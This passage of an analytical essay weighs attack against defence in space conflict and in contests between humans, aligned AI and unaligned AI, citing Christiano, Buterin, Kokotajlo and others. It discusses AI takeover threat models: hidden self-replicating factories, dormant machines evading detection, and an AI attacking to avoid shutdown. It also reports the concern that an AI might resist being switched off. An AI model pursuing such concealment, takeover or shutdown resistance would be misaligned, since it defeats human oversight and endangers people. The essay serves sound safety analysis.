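The damage depends on what the projectile hits. In 2013 a meteor exploded about 30 kilometres above Chelyabinsk in Russia with roughly four times this energy. About 1,500 people needed medical help, many because of broken glass, but nobody died. The Earth's atmosphere would probably stop a one-kilogram projectile even higher up. A settlement on the Moon would have no air above it to absorb the explosion.

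To deliver the 100,000 megatons in Sagan and Ostro's example, an attacker would have to accelerate about 930 tonnes to a tenth of the speed of light. Even with perfect efficiency, that would take about two-thirds of the energy humanity uses in a year. An attacker could ruin a planet with far less energy by steering an asteroid into it. Fast projectiles make more sense against small settlements, when the attacker wants to leave them no time to respond.

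### Between planets and between stars

Unless a weapon travels at the speed of light, light from its launch reaches the target first. If the weapon covers a distance d at speed v, the longest possible warning is d/v − d/c, where c is the speed of light.

| Weapon | Warning from Mars at its average distance | Warning from the nearest star |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at 107 km a second | 24 days | About 11,700 years |
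| Projectile at 10% of light speed | 1 hour 53 minutes | 38 years |
| Projectile at 90% of light speed | 83 seconds | Nearly 6 months |
| Laser | None | None |

The defender gets this much time only if it notices the launch. If it first sees a projectile moving at 90% of light speed when the projectile appears as far away as the Sun is from Earth, it has less than a minute before impact.

Lasers give no warning, but the attacker has to predict where the target will be, and a habitat, unlike a planet, can dodge. Light takes 12.5 minutes to travel between Mars and the Earth at their average distance. An attacker on Mars therefore sees a habitat near Earth as it was 12.5 minutes ago, and the beam takes another 12.5 minutes to arrive. If the habitat changes its speed by one metre a second during that time, it will be at most 1.5 kilometres from where the attacker expected it, and the attacker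 can sweep the beam over that area. From the nearest star, the total delay is 8.4 years, and the same change in speed would move the habitat about 265,000 kilometres, more than two-thirds of the distance to the Moon.

Laser beams also spread. An infrared beam from a mirror one kilometre wide would be about half a kilometre across after travelling from Mars, and nearly 100,000 kilometres across after travelling from the nearest star. An interstellar laser would therefore need a far larger mirror to do much damage.

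Attacks within the solar system are therefore more dangerous than attacks between stars, because the planets are close enough for an attacker to aim accurately and strike within hours. A defender in another star system usually has years to prepare, unless the attacker hides.

Hiding a powered ship is hard because its engine and equipment give off heat that stands out against the cold of space. Gwern Branwen's essay *Colder Wars* argues that an asteroid or comet is much easier to hide. An attacker could cover it with soot and launch it from the target's own outer solar system. The victims might never learn who was responsible, so they could not reliably threaten to retaliate. On Earth, by contrast, satellites can trace a missile to its launch site, and scientists can often link the fallout from a bomb to the country that made it.

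Branwen concludes that pre-emptive strikes in space are almost guaranteed, but the essay's own arguments don't justify that much confidence. Defenders can bury large lasers deep in a planet and use its oceans to absorb their waste heat, while a ship has to carry its weapons and cooling. Branwen admits that it is unclear who would win if the attacker put lasers on an incoming asteroid too.

### Would settling space lead to war?

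The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark skies* (2020) that space colonies would create severe dangers instead of insuring humanity against disaster. A review by Perkovich (2022) quotes his complaint that advocates of settlement have given little thought to whether large-scale violence would come with it.

Founders Pledge summarises Deudney's reasons. Settlers might come to have very different aims from people on Earth, and they could ruin Earth without harming their own home. They would also need to move asteroids for mining, which would give them the skills to use asteroids as weapons. Mars is closer than Earth to the main asteroid belt, and because its gravity is weaker, lifting a kilogram away from it takes about a fifth as much energy as it does from Earth. A Martian colony might therefore gain military superiority while its population was still small.

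This assumes that Martians would see the whole Earth as an enemy. Founders Pledge thinks it equally plausible that rivalries between countries on Earth would continue in space. In that case, a colony would have allies on Earth and would not want to destroy it. The Space Review objects that France and Germany always share a border, while the distance between Mars and the Earth varies from 54.6 to 401 million kilometres. Lessons from wars between neighbours may therefore not apply to planets.

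Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, extended Deudney's argument to other star systems. In a 2018 article for Nautilus, Torres predicted that settlers on different worlds would evolve, alter their own bodies and develop separate cultures, until they could hardly understand one another and so would struggle to trust each other. If one group built weapons to defend itself, another might take this as preparation for an attack and build more of its own, even if both wanted peace. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

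On Earth, governments reduce such fears by keeping order. Torres doubts that any government could do this across space. If settlers 20 light-years away called for help, the message would take 20 years to arrive, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 80 to reach them. Deterrence might fail too, because a victim with billions of possible attackers might not know which one to punish. Torres concludes in the journal *Futures* that every second of delay in colonising space is "immensely desirable" (quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018).

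The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that Torres treats very different distances alike. He considers delays of minutes or hours within the solar system trivial, and delays of years between nearby stars comparable to those in ancient empires. Only delays of thousands of years or more, he argues, would produce even some of the consequences Torres expects.

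Ćirković also thinks that interstellar war would rarely be worthwhile. Defenders would have an advantage of several orders of magnitude in scouting, supplies and concentrating their forces. They could also destroy whatever the attackers had come to take, while billions of other stars would be undefended. The galaxy-wrecking weapons Torres describes seem fanciful to Ćirković. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take at least as much energy as would be released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns.

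These are strong arguments against wars of conquest between stars. They are weaker against wars meant to destroy a rival, since the attacker does not need to bring anything home. They also have little bearing on a conflict between Mars and Earth, where Deudney's argument is strongest. Ćirković calls it naive to think that a colony on Mars would lead to deadly conflict, but does so without discussing asteroid weapons.

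Ćirković's other main argument is that human aggression comes from natural selection, so beings that no longer reproduce biologically should be more peaceful. But two AI systems could compete for the same energy without any evolved aggression, and Ćirković accepts that different goals can cause conflict. *Risks of space colonization* (Kovic, 2021) takes a middle position. It calls settling space humanity's best chance of long-term survival, but argues that people should start working on rules for it first.

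### Weapons that nobody can stop

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines a war between two galaxies. Each side controls the energy of all its stars, and neither can break the known laws of physics. Millidge concludes that the attacker would need far more resources than the defender and could almost never wipe out a civilisation that had prepared.

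Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours explains that a defender does not have to destroy a fast projectile, because a small sideways push far enough away will make it miss. He adds that an invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives, which makes it visible and requires more fuel. If a rocket needs 20 tonnes at launch for every tonne it brings up to speed, it needs 400 tonnes for every tonne it also has to stop.

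The most dangerous weapon in the war Millidge describes is a laser powered by a whole galaxy, which could release enough energy in a few milliseconds to blow the Earth apart. To focus its beam on a target 300 kilometres wide in the next galaxy, the equipment would have to be wider than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. But the attacker could only see where the target was millions of years ago, so a civilisation could protect itself by living in billions of habitats that change course at random.

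Millidge's conclusion depends on both sides being equally advanced and careful. A young civilisation could lose everything in a first strike, and an attacker who hated its rival might accept a long war. Wiblin points out that humanity today is in the worst position, since nearly everyone lives on one planet whose path anyone can predict.

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, expects attack to beat defence eventually. Stone imagines self-replicating machines that study a civilisation's defences and redesign themselves to overcome them. Stone also gives the example of vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter it reached. If it can be triggered, no defence would work, and someone in just one of billions of star systems could destroy all the others.

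In a comment on Stone's essay, the philosopher Toby Ord offers a simple model of this problem. Suppose that in each century every settled world has a 10% chance of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the others too. With n worlds, the chance of losing everything in a century is roughly:

0.1ⁿ + n/1,000,000

The first term shrinks as people settle more worlds, but the second grows. The total risk is lowest at six worlds, where it is about seven in a million. With a million worlds, the exact figure is 63%. In the formula for common-cause failure, each new settlement adds protection against separate failures but also raises c. Ord calls the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary, but the model shows that dispersal can eventually make a civilisation less safe.

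Stone and Millidge differ mainly over whether such weapons can exist. Distance favours the defender if known physics sets the limits, but it gives no protection if somebody can trigger vacuum decay. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thinks an advanced civilisation could detect self-replicating machines and destroy them before they became too numerous. Finnveden also notes that Stone's 50% estimate for vacuum decay came from a survey about whether it is possible at all. The same survey gave a much lower probability that technology could cause it. Stone acknowledges that most people who have discussed the question with him disagree that attack would win.

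### People against machines

Most of these arguments compare two sides with similar needs. The balance changes if one side includes people and the other has only machines.

Heat makes people easy to find. The Mars settlement described earlier gives off nearly 11.8 megawatts, while a dormant machine might need only 10 watts to run a clock and listen for a signal. A telescope would have to be about 1,100 times closer to detect the machine's heat than to detect the settlement's. Sunlight would also warm the machine, but that would make it look like an ordinary rock. Sagan and Ostro estimated that 150 million asteroids at least 10 metres across cross the Earth's orbit, so a search would take a long time.

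An AI agent might also be able to shut down for 50 years and restart after its enemies have stopped looking for it. People can't do this because they need a constant supply of air. Nobody has tested whether the hardware needed to run a large AI model would still work after being switched off for decades.

A few hidden machines could be enough to build an army. In 1980 a NASA study group described a 100-tonne factory that could build a copy of itself on the Moon in a year. If every copy did the same, one factory would become a million in 20 years. A human population growing as fast as the Hutterites would roughly double in that time. Nobody has built such a factory, and one that could produce advanced chips would be much harder to make.

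If this became possible, it would be very hard to eliminate the machines. If an attacker had a 95% chance of finding and destroying each of 100 hidden factories, the chance of destroying all of them would be only 0.6%. Human settlements would be much easier to find. If the chance for each of 100 settlements were 99.9%, the attacker would have a 90% chance of destroying them all.

An AI with hidden factories could risk a war it might lose, because it would probably survive to rebuild. People could still threaten the AI's mines, power stations and chip factories, which would be as hot and visible as a city. An AI that hid everything would have to give up most of its growth. An aligned AI could also hide factories and promise to retaliate if anyone attacked the people it serves. That might deter an enemy, but if deterrence failed, those people would die even though the factories survived.

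Dodging an attack would also take more fuel for people than for AI agents. A habitat in deep space would need at least as much shielding as the Mars settlement, about 157 tonnes per person, and would have to carry it every time it changed course. For the same change of speed, moving each person would take more than 200 times as much fuel as moving a 0.7-tonne AI server with its solar panels and radiators.

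## The cost to an aligned AI of defending people

Unlike an unaligned AI, an aligned AI has to protect people's bodies as well as its own servers. Christiano calls this problem human fragility and lists it among 11 ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. If keeping people alive takes enough resources, humans and their AI could fall behind a rival that started with far fewer.

Christiano argues that an aligned AI may have to keep people alive both because they want to live and because they are the source of its instructions. People don't yet know what they want the long-run future to look like, and they need time to work it out and tell the AI. An AI whose goal has nothing to do with people, such as making paperclips, doesn't have this problem, because its goal can be stored in a file with copies in several places. An AI whose goal is to do whatever Maria wants needs her alive, because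 even a long record of her opinions would help only with questions she had already considered.

An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people rely on. It would lose no paperclips by carrying out the threat, unless it still needed human workers. An aligned AI can't make the same threat in return.

Christiano adds that the asymmetry may also favour humans. An AI's values exist in machines that depend on complicated infrastructure, which may be a greater liability than people's dependence on ecosystems. The drone attacks on Amazon's data centres show how exposed that infrastructure can be. But an aligned AI also needs chips and electricity, so the side defending people has both weaknesses. Attacks on infrastructure favour humans only if they can manage without their AI for longer than the unaligned AI can manage without its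 data centres.

An attacker may be able to redirect an aligned AI without killing anyone. Paul Christiano writes that if an AI does whatever he wants, someone can redirect it by changing what he wants, even though the AI remains perfectly obedient. People could protect themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano expects them to find this much harder to accept than physical isolation from something frightening.

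Some ideas may also be easier to spread than others. Christiano, who credits Wei Dai with emphasising this danger, gives the example of the view that the universe should be made as complex as possible. If this view is easier to argue for than what most people value, its supporters can gain influence through persuasion in a way that people with subtler values can't. Christiano thinks this matters more than the danger to one AI's principals, because it could happen before powerful AI exists.

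Defending people against manipulation is also harder than manipulating them, because a manipulator can easily check whether someone has changed their mind, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from good arguments. A defender that blocked both would stop people from learning.

### A model of the defence burden

Suppose humans and aligned AI hold 99 units of resources and an unaligned AI holds 1. Both sides could grow at a rate g, but the human side spends a fraction d of its growth on defence, so it grows at only g(1 − d). After t years, the human side has this many times the resources of the unaligned AI:

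99e^(−gdt)

The two sides are equal when this falls to 1, which happens after:

t = ln(99) / (gd)

The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. If g is 0.3 (growth of about 35% a year) and d is 0.2, parity takes about 77 years. If d is 0.05, parity takes 306 years. These values of g and d are assumptions, because nobody has measured either for a world with advanced AI.

| Human side's starting share | Growth spent on defence | Years until parity (g = 0.3) |
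|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 306 |
| 99% | 20% | 77 |
| 99% | 50% | 31 |
| 60% | 5% | 27 |
| 60% | 20% | 7 |
| 60% | 50% | 3 |

The outcome depends heavily on the share of resources people start with. In a comment on Christiano's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and didn't fight each other would probably keep at least 99%. But Shah was unsure how they would reach that position, and worried more that people would fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AI anyway. In that case, Shah expected the AIs to end up with most of the resources.

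Growth this fast would also reach physical limits well before 77 years. If energy use rises in proportion to resources, starting from today's level, then with d at 0.2, after about 37 years the two sides together would use as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The human side would still have 91% of the resources at that point, and if growth stopped there, the two sides might never reach parity.

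If the industry stayed on Earth, its heat would endanger people before that. A nuclear-powered industry would reach the 400-fold increase described earlier, at which the heat is deadly, after about 25 years. Besides providing masks and shelters, an aligned AI defending people would have to slow its industry's growth or move the industry into space, and stop the unaligned AI from heating the planet.

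People also want to spend some of their wealth on living well. If they took half their side's growth as higher living standards and spent another 20% on defence, the two sides would reach parity after 22 years. Christiano considers a similar case, in which an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on influencing the future while humans spend a tenth of theirs. The AI might end up with about 10% of the influence. He expects this to be a one-time loss, which the majority might partly recover by taxing savers.

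### Fixed costs and rising costs

In the model, defence always takes the same fraction of growth. But many protective measures cost a certain amount per person, and the number of people may change little while the economy grows.

Suppose defence takes a constant six units or so a year, which is 20% of the human side's growth at the start. The human side's share falls from 99% to about 98.8% and never goes lower. Growth would also quickly reduce the share of output needed for the sealed shelters described earlier. At $7,700 per person, the materials for eight billion people would cost about $62 trillion, more than half of the world's annual output. After ten years of growth at the model's rate, output would be 20 times larger, and the same materials would cost less than 3% of it.

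The resources needed to protect software might also grow little with the number of people protected, because everyone can use the same corrected program. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expects computer security to favour defenders eventually. He argues that if good bug-finding AI is widely available, developers can run it on their own code before releasing it. His evidence is thin, since it includes a trend in bug rates that he had an AI research tool compile. And attackers who got such an AI first would have the advantage for a while.

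Defence won't take a fixed amount of resources if defenders have to answer each new weapon with a new defence. Whether they can keep up then depends on how many resources a defence takes compared with the attack it stops. With 99 times the attackers' resources, the human side can sustain a ratio of at most 99 to 1, even if it uses everything it has. In *Six thoughts on AI safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) thinks 5,000 biology experts preparing for attacks would have a good chance against 50 planning them, a ratio of 100 to 1. Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that the ratio might be well over 100 to 1 for the worst biological threats.

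Barak and Greenblatt were guessing, and Barak said he was no biologist. The earlier comparison of the cost of smallpox vaccine with the cost of making horsepox gives a ratio of 10,000 to 1, but it covers only one vaccine and one virus. An aligned AI could reduce its costs by choosing broad defences, such as respirators, where they exist.

### A sudden attack

In the model, the unaligned AI slowly catches up. It could instead try to win in a day, which the formula doesn't capture.

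If an attack destroyed 90% of the human side's resources and growth then continued as before, the two sides would reach parity after 38 years instead of 77. The attack would have to destroy about 99% to bring immediate parity. In a more extreme example from Greenblatt, an AI with 0.1% of the world's resources destroys 99.95% of its opponents' resources. It would then have about twice as much as they had left, and could outgrow them.

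Barak expects attacks on this scale to be disproportionately difficult, and guesses that destroying 99% of the population might take at least ten times as much effort as destroying 90%. Greenblatt thinks it would more likely take about twice as much. Barak points out that terrorists find it much harder to kill a thousand people in one attack than in many small ones. Greenblatt replies that terrorists may gain less from killing more people at once. The record of terrorism can't settle the question, because no terrorist group has had the abilities of an advanced AI.

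An attack can also harm people without destroying many resources. A pandemic could kill most of an aligned AI's principals and leave its factories running. In the model, these deaths would hardly change the balance.

Suppose the unaligned AI has a 1% chance each year of succeeding in a surprise attack. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 77 years is 54%, so the human side would probably lose that way before it lost the race for resources. Now suppose that raising d from 0.05 to 0.2 would reduce the annual risk to 0.1%. After 30 years, the human side's share would be 94% instead of 98%, but the chance of a successful attack during that time would be 3% instead of 26%. With these invented numbers, the extra defence is well worth losing four percentage points of share. A government that looked only at economic growth would spend too little on defence.

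*AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that wants to survive and expects to be shut down may attack even if it will probably fail, because it prefers a small chance of victory to certain defeat. An AI that faithfully follows its owner's orders might also attack. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* warns that once many people have such AIs, the worst of those people could strike first while others hope for peace. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) criticizes alignment work more broadly, arguing that much of it speeds up dangerous capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to dangerous technologies.

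*AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* recommends several imperfect layers of defence, so that one layer stops what another misses. It also presents a "single domain theorem", which says that if an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, defences in the other domains can't prevent it. This is true almost by definition, but it is unclear whether any such domain exists. A pathogen that killed nearly everyone might be enough for a takeover, but a successful hack of the banking system probably wouldn't be.

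### Stopping the minority

Christiano himself concludes that a large majority can often stop a minority from doing something bad without copying the minority. If governments with 99% of the world's resources found an AI threatening to release a plague, they could seize its servers instead of keeping people behind defences for 77 years.

The unaligned AI would then have to spend resources on hiding, guarding its machines and repairing damage. Let u be the fraction of its growth that this takes. Parity now comes after:

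t = ln(99) / (g(d − u))

If d is 0.2 and u is 0.15, the AI takes 306 years to catch up, the same as if the human side had spent 5% and the AI nothing. If u is at least as large as d, the AI never catches up. The cost of protecting people therefore matters only to the extent that it exceeds the cost of protecting the AI. An AI with large data centres and factories has a lot to guard, and one that doesn't build them gives up much of its growth.

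But a majority is harder to organise than the model implies. In a comment on Christiano's post, Finnveden noted that large groups pay for most public goods, such as reducing the risk of extinction, while small groups benefit just as much. The 99 units would also belong to many governments and companies, and each could hope that the others would pay for the defence. An unaligned AI that acts as one agent doesn't have to negotiate over who pays.

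The law restricts defenders as well. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI working for a company or government must obey the law, while its enemy can hack into computers, steal money and use it to hire people. Police usually have to wait for a crime and have no authority in other countries. An army can act abroad, but that may start a war. Defenders do have legal access to money, staff and the authorities, and the public is more likely to trust them. A government could also give them more powers, though these might threaten people's freedom.

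### Finding an attack early

Barak argues that detection is even more important than prevention for the most dangerous threats. If an AI company's model refuses to help someone make a weapon, that person can try again elsewhere and needs to succeed only once, but if somebody is watching for such attempts, the attacker has to escape notice every time. With a 10% chance of detection at each of 30 independent steps, an attacker has only a 4% chance of completing them all unseen. An attacker who finds a blind spot that hides every step has much better odds.

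In the growth model, finding the unaligned AI early helps only modestly. With d at 0.2, a ten-year delay makes the AI just 1.8 times larger relative to the human side. The danger is that a hidden AI could use that time to copy itself to many places or prepare a surprise attack, and by then a larger budget might not be enough to stop it.

Early detection also reduces how long people have to endure an attack. If monitors find a new pathogen while it is still in one city, a government may be able to isolate that city for a few weeks. Once it has spread worldwide, billions of people may need clean air and protected food for months. Equipment such as masks would still have to be in storage already, because there might not be time to make it after a warning.

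### Who would build the defences?

Buterin's essay replies to *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its two endings, a misaligned superintelligence kills most people with biological weapons in 2030 and hunts down the survivors with drones. Buterin objects that in this forecast the AI gains enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are today. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

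Buterin guesses that better air could reduce the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. That would be about enough to stop measles from spreading, since a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. The air-cleaning figure looks optimistic for today's technology, given the weak results from the Australian care homes, but Buterin assumes much wider use and expects AI to improve the technology.

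Buterin concedes that these measures don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized drones, and he doesn't claim that people would win easily. He hopes that an AI already in a strong position would not risk an attack that might fail. Even that depends on the AI not controlling everyone's physical security, not being able to hack all the defences at once, and not having persuaded people that they don't need any.

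Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the forecast's bad ending nobody has an aligned superintelligence to build the defences. The misaligned ones build everything, and could quietly neglect any defences that might stop them. Tom Davidson suggested having human experts list promising defences themselves and then checking whether the AI had left out any good ones. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what an omission meant, since companies already neglect useful safety measures without anyone concluding that the companies are evil.

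Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo feared that an aligned AI six months behind would lose, because its rival might invent an attack that the aligned AI hadn't thought of. Davidson thought six months would matter little if an AI needed years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. At the model's growth rate, a six-month lead gives an AI only 16% more resources, which supports Davidson if the contest depends on industrial capacity but doesn't address Kokotajlo's worry about a new kind of weapon.

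In the same discussion, Yudkowsky doubted that defensive AI would arrive in time, and asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. As his question suggests, a defence can be technically possible and still not exist when people need it. The defence-burden model omits this risk because it assumes that spending on defence provides protection immediately.

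### Isolation, surveillance and delegation

The strongest protection could require people to live very differently. Greenblatt suggests that defence against the worst biological weapons might mean moving everyone into the equivalent of a maximum-security laboratory, or turning them into emulated minds. Christiano thinks storing people and reviving them later could work, but that most would be very unhappy with it and it almost certainly won't be necessary. Even a few months of isolation could be hard to maintain. Barak takes the covid-19 restrictions as evidence that governments can act quickly and strictly, but a commenter replied that those measures used up a lot of political support, which might make people less willing to accept them again.

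Surveillance would make it easier to find an attacker. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* argues that an AI guarding one home can't just wait for an attack, because a rival could cut off the power or destroy its processor with a laser. It concludes that the AI would have to monitor and control a huge part of the world to be truly safe. That conclusion is too strong for most threats, since backup power and a copy of the AI elsewhere would deal with both examples. It is more convincing for a weapon that nobody can survive, because defenders have to find it before anyone uses it.

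Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a surveillance system and turn it against people. Kokotajlo replies that some threats are too hard to guard against directly. Most countries deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour wouldn't be practical. Barak also sees a conflict between monitoring and privacy, and suggests that running AI on people's own devices is one way to ease it. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), Buterin discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom, a description that fits masks better than cameras in every home.

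Buterin suggests that everyone have a loyal AI on their own device to check what they read and hear for manipulation. It wouldn't have to be as capable as the manipulator, because the person and the AI would work together. If giving everyone an AI took too long, protecting politicians, officials and key programmers might be enough. But people would have to trust the AI's judgement about which arguments they should hear, and a flaw in a widely used one could mislead everyone who relied on it.

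People might have to delegate other decisions too. Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman AI, where you may know that your opponent is gaining better positions but can't stop it unless you let your own AI choose the moves. If an aligned AI has to wait for people to understand and approve each step, it could lose to an AI that doesn't wait. Christiano replies that people can give their AI a general instruction, such as to gain useful resources and leave them in control, without planning the details. That helps with investment, but it is less reassuring when the AI's best option is to seal off a city.

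### Protection that people refuse

The number of people a protective measure saves depends on how many will use it as well as how well it works. Suppose sealed homes would save 99% of the people who lived in them, but only half the population would agree to live in one. The homes would save about 50% of people. Masks and filtered air that saved 80% of users and were acceptable to 90% of people would save 72%, so an AI that planned only for sealed homes because they protect best would let more people die.

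How much it matters that people refuse protection depends on what the protection is for. If the aim is to save the species, or to keep somebody alive to give the AI instructions, a few thousand volunteers in sealed shelters might be enough. If the aim is to do what people want, locking them in against their will defeats it. But refusing protection can also endanger others. An infected person who refuses quarantine, for example, may kill their neighbours. Governments already use force in such cases, and an aligned AI acting for a whole population might have reason to support that.

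An AI might also argue that people would accept the protection if they thought about it longer. Christiano wants AI to follow what people would prefer on reflection, rather than what they say at the moment. Dai objected that such an AI might resist someone's attempt to switch it off because it believed, perhaps wrongly, that they would want it to keep running. Christiano answered that it may be safer to make AI always accept correction, even when people would prefer otherwise on reflection. Under that rule, the AI could warn people who refused to enter a shelter, but it couldn't lock them inside.

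Manipulation makes people harder to defend, because an attacker could persuade them to refuse the protection they need. If the aligned AI always accepts their refusal, the attacker can easily get past its defences, but if it can dismiss a refusal as the result of manipulation, it can overrule anyone. People could reduce the problem by deciding before an attack which emergency measures they would accept and who could end them. An attacker would have less chance to influence those decisions, though they might turn out badly in a crisis nobody had foreseen.
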